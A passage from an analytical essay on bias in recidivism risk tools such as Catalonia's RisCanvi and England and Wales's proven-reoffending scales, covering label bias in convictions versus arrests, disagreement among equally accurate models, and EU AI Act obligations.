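RisCanvi misses most recidivists because it flags so few people. Predicting that nobody would recidivate would have been right 71% of the time, almost as often as RisCanvi was. The new models find far more recidivists, partly because they flag five to seven times as many people. Lowering RisCanvi's cut-off might have achieved some of the same improvement.

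Some of the groups, which are defined by age, sex and nationality, are small. If women made up the same share of the test group as of the whole dataset, the test group included only about 70 women, of whom perhaps 45 did not recidivate. Wrongly flagging one more of them would raise the women's false positive rate by about two points. It is therefore partly luck that the largest gap is only 0.5 points, though the improvement in false negatives over RisCanvi is large enough to take more seriously.

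Singh and Castillo show that better models are possible with the official definition of recidivism. They did not train a model on re-arrests for comparison, so their results don't show that this definition makes a tool fairer than arrests would.

### Accurate models that disagree about the same person

A person's rating can also depend on which points system the prison chooses. Singh and Castillo collected 78 systems, all nearly as accurate as the best one on the training data and with similarly small gaps between groups. On average, two of these systems gave the same rating to 91% of people. But for about 30% of the people tested, or roughly 560, at least one system gave a different rating from the others. Most of these people had scores close to the cut-off.

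Equal accuracy guarantees much less agreement than this. Suppose ten models are each wrong about 30% of people. If they all make the same mistakes, they always agree. If the mistakes are spread evenly, three models are wrong about each person and seven are right, so 21 (3 × 7) of the 45 pairs of models disagree, and agreement falls to 53%. Singh and Castillo prove a general version of this lower limit on agreement.

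Their remedy is the lowest-score rule in the table, which flags someone only if all the models do. They justify it by citing the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour. Compared with a single points system, the rule cut the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. The rule cannot correct label bias, because all 78 models learned from the same outcome. If courts convict one group more readily for the same conduct, the models may all give that group scores that are too high.

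### What foreigners' error rates could mean

The audit by Dribia Data Research found that the full version of RisCanvi wrongly rated foreigners as high risk for general recidivism 0.56 times as often as it did Spaniards. The screening version missed foreign recidivists 1.9 times as often as Spanish ones. Judged by the official outcome, RisCanvi therefore seems to underestimate foreigners' risk.

The same puzzle arose in Pennsylvania, where the tool seemed to underestimate Black people's risk. The police may stop foreigners more often, and judges may be more likely to hold them on remand for fear that they will leave the country. Either would raise foreigners' recorded recidivism even if they behaved no differently. But foreigners who leave Catalonia and commit crimes elsewhere probably don't appear in its prison records, which would make their recorded rate too low. The audits don't measure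 any of these effects. They also compare people by nationality, so they can't show how RisCanvi treats Spanish citizens from ethnic minorities.

Another outside audit, Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, does not settle the question either. According to Women in AI, it relied on interviews and on public data about prisoners and recidivism. Public recidivism figures don't include crimes the authorities never detected.

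### What convictions filter out and what they leave in

The best argument for using convictions is that a conviction requires strong evidence or a guilty plea. Counting convictions instead of arrests should therefore exclude most of the innocent people who would otherwise be counted as reoffenders.

As in Pennsylvania, it does not bring back the offenders whom police never arrested. The chance that an offence leads to a conviction is

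P(arrest) × P(charge, if arrested) × P(conviction, if charged).

Any racial difference in the first factor affects the result, and later decisions can enlarge, reduce or reverse that difference. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 400 people in each group reoffend. Police arrest 75% of the reoffenders in A and 50% of those in B. They also arrest 60 innocent people in A and 20 in B, and courts convict 5% of the innocent people arrested.

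| Outcome counted | A | B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffence | 400 | 400 | 1.0 |
| Re-arrest | 360 | 220 | 1.6 |
| Conviction, if courts convict 60% of arrested reoffenders in both groups | 183 | 121 | 1.5 |
| Conviction, if they convict 70% in A and 50% in B | 213 | 101 | 2.1 |
| Conviction, if they convict 50% in A and 75% in B | 153 | 151 | 1.0 |

When courts treat both groups alike, counting convictions removes nearly all the mistaken arrests, but group A still appears to reoffend 1.5 times as often as group B. In the last row, the groups look equal only because bias in the courts happens to cancel bias in policing.

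Convictions also miss more reoffenders than re-arrests do. Suppose a tool flags 70% of reoffenders and 30% of other people in both groups, so its actual false positive rate is 30%. The measured rate is 36% in A and 40% in B when the outcome is re-arrest, and 41% and 43% when it is conviction, as in the third row. Switching to convictions halves the gap between the groups but moves both rates further from the actual 30%, which an auditor who looked only at the gap would miss.

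Plea bargaining can bring some innocent people back into the data, because a defendant in jail may plead guilty as the quickest way to get home. If judges detain one group more readily, as New York's judges did with Black defendants, that group may therefore have more convictions based on weak evidence. Prosecutors may also drop charges more often for people with better lawyers.

Counting returns to prison makes the measure depend on sentencing as well, because two people convicted of the same crime may receive different sentences. It can also count people who committed no new crime. RisCanvi's definition avoids most of this problem by requiring a new offence, but American measures often include returns for breaking release conditions. A summary by the Diocese of Worcester (2025) reports that 11,041 people were recalled to prison in England and Wales in one recent quarter, 74% of them for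 non-compliance and 22% for a charge of further offending. A tool that predicted recall would mainly be predicting non-compliance with supervision.

Recall rates also differ by ethnicity. ADR UK's *Ethnic disparities in recall on licence* found the highest rate, about 43%, among Gypsy, Irish Traveller and Romany people. It warns that decisions after sentencing may reproduce or amplify disparities from earlier stages.

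### Proven reoffending in England and Wales

Singh and Castillo appear to be mistaken in naming OASys, the assessment system used in England and Wales, as a tool that relies on re-arrest. Craik, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revalidation*, a Ministry of Justice study, that the official tools predict proven reoffending, which they counted as offences committed within two years that led to a conviction or a caution (a formal warning given without a trial). One of these tools is the reconviction scale that researchers tested on Texas records. The tools are widely used, as Statewatch reports in *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*.

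Craik and colleagues followed 81,258 people who began a community sentence or left prison under supervision in the second half of 2018. The table compares predicted and actual rates for two tools in use, one for any reoffence and one for serious non-sexual violence. The predicted rates are calculated from the actual rates and errors that the Ministry of Justice published with the study.

| Rate | White | Black | Mixed | Asian |
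|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffence, predicted | 52.8% | 51.8% | 57.2% | 43.3% |
| Any reoffence, proven | 48.9% | 49.0% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Serious violence, predicted | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Serious violence, proven | 1.6% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 1.5% |

The general tool overpredicted reoffending by about 3 to 4 points in every group. The violence tool's predictions were close for white people, but Black people had 56% more proven serious violence than it predicted, and people of mixed ethnicity had 59% more. As with PATTERN, the American federal prison tool, measuring general reoffending leads to a different conclusion about racial bias than measuring violent reoffending. The general tool was worse at ranking people by risk within the Black and mixed groups than within the white and Asian groups.

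For unequal treatment to explain the whole gap between Black and white people in the violence results, police and courts would have to miss about 40% of the white people who committed serious violence, even if they missed none of the Black people. For PATTERN's violent score, the figure was 24%. But a 40% difference is easier to reach with convictions than with arrests, because it can build up over several stages. It would be enough for white offenders to be 16% less likely than Black offenders to pass each of three stages (arrest, charge and conviction). I think a real difference in serious violence, or a factor the tool leaves out, probably explains at least part of the gap, but conviction data can't show how much.

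Craik and colleagues acknowledge that their figures leave out crimes that nobody reported or that led to no conviction. Recall also limits what the figures can measure, because someone sent back to prison for missing appointments can no longer reoffend in the community. Recall or a prison sentence for something else ended the follow-up early for about 10% of people in the analysis of any reoffending and about 20% in the analysis of serious reoffending. Their missing outcomes resemble those of jailed defendants in New York. If probation officers recall one group more readily, its proven reoffending will look too low.

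Convictions also take time. Craik and colleagues allowed about two years after the follow-up for cases to reach a verdict, and with RisCanvi it takes five years to confirm that someone has not recidivated. In Catalonia, the recidivism rate was 44% for people released from 2010 to 2014 but only 29% for those released in 2019, whose follow-up included the pandemic. A model that reproduced the older rate would overpredict recidivism in the 2019 group by about half, similar to the problem researchers found in Chicago.

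A tool can also use police data to predict convictions. *Risk of serious violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (2025) explored whether data from police, prisons and probation could improve predictions in England and Wales. Police data may well help, but they could also make the scores reflect differences in policing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which covers Catalonia but not England and Wales, classes tools that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* explains that such systems face rules on risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. This last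 duty is the most relevant to label bias because it should make developers explain why a conviction or a return to prison can stand in for a new crime, though the Act does not prescribe which outcome to use.

Singh and Castillo cite the Act's rule on feedback loops as a reason to avoid re-arrest data. A feedback loop arises when a tool's output influences the data it later learns from, for example if high scores lead to closer supervision, which uncovers more offences. The rule covers systems that keep learning after they enter use. RisCanvi's weights have not changed since 2017, so the rule may not apply to the current version, although the general duty to check for bias would. Convictions can also feed such a loop if closer supervision leads to more prosecutions.

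None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments published in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for this category of system, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are covered only if they are substantially modified later, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. RisCanvi could therefore keep its present form until 2030. Even then, people may dispute how much of it the Act covers. The formulas for three of its five risks, including violent recidivism, use weights that experts chose by hand, and Dribia Data Research does not consider those formulas to be AI.

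The amendments also broaden the legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Developers may use such data only when strictly necessary and with safeguards such as access controls and timely deletion. This could allow an audit of RisCanvi by ethnicity as well as nationality, but Orrick notes that the amendment does not require anyone to do one.
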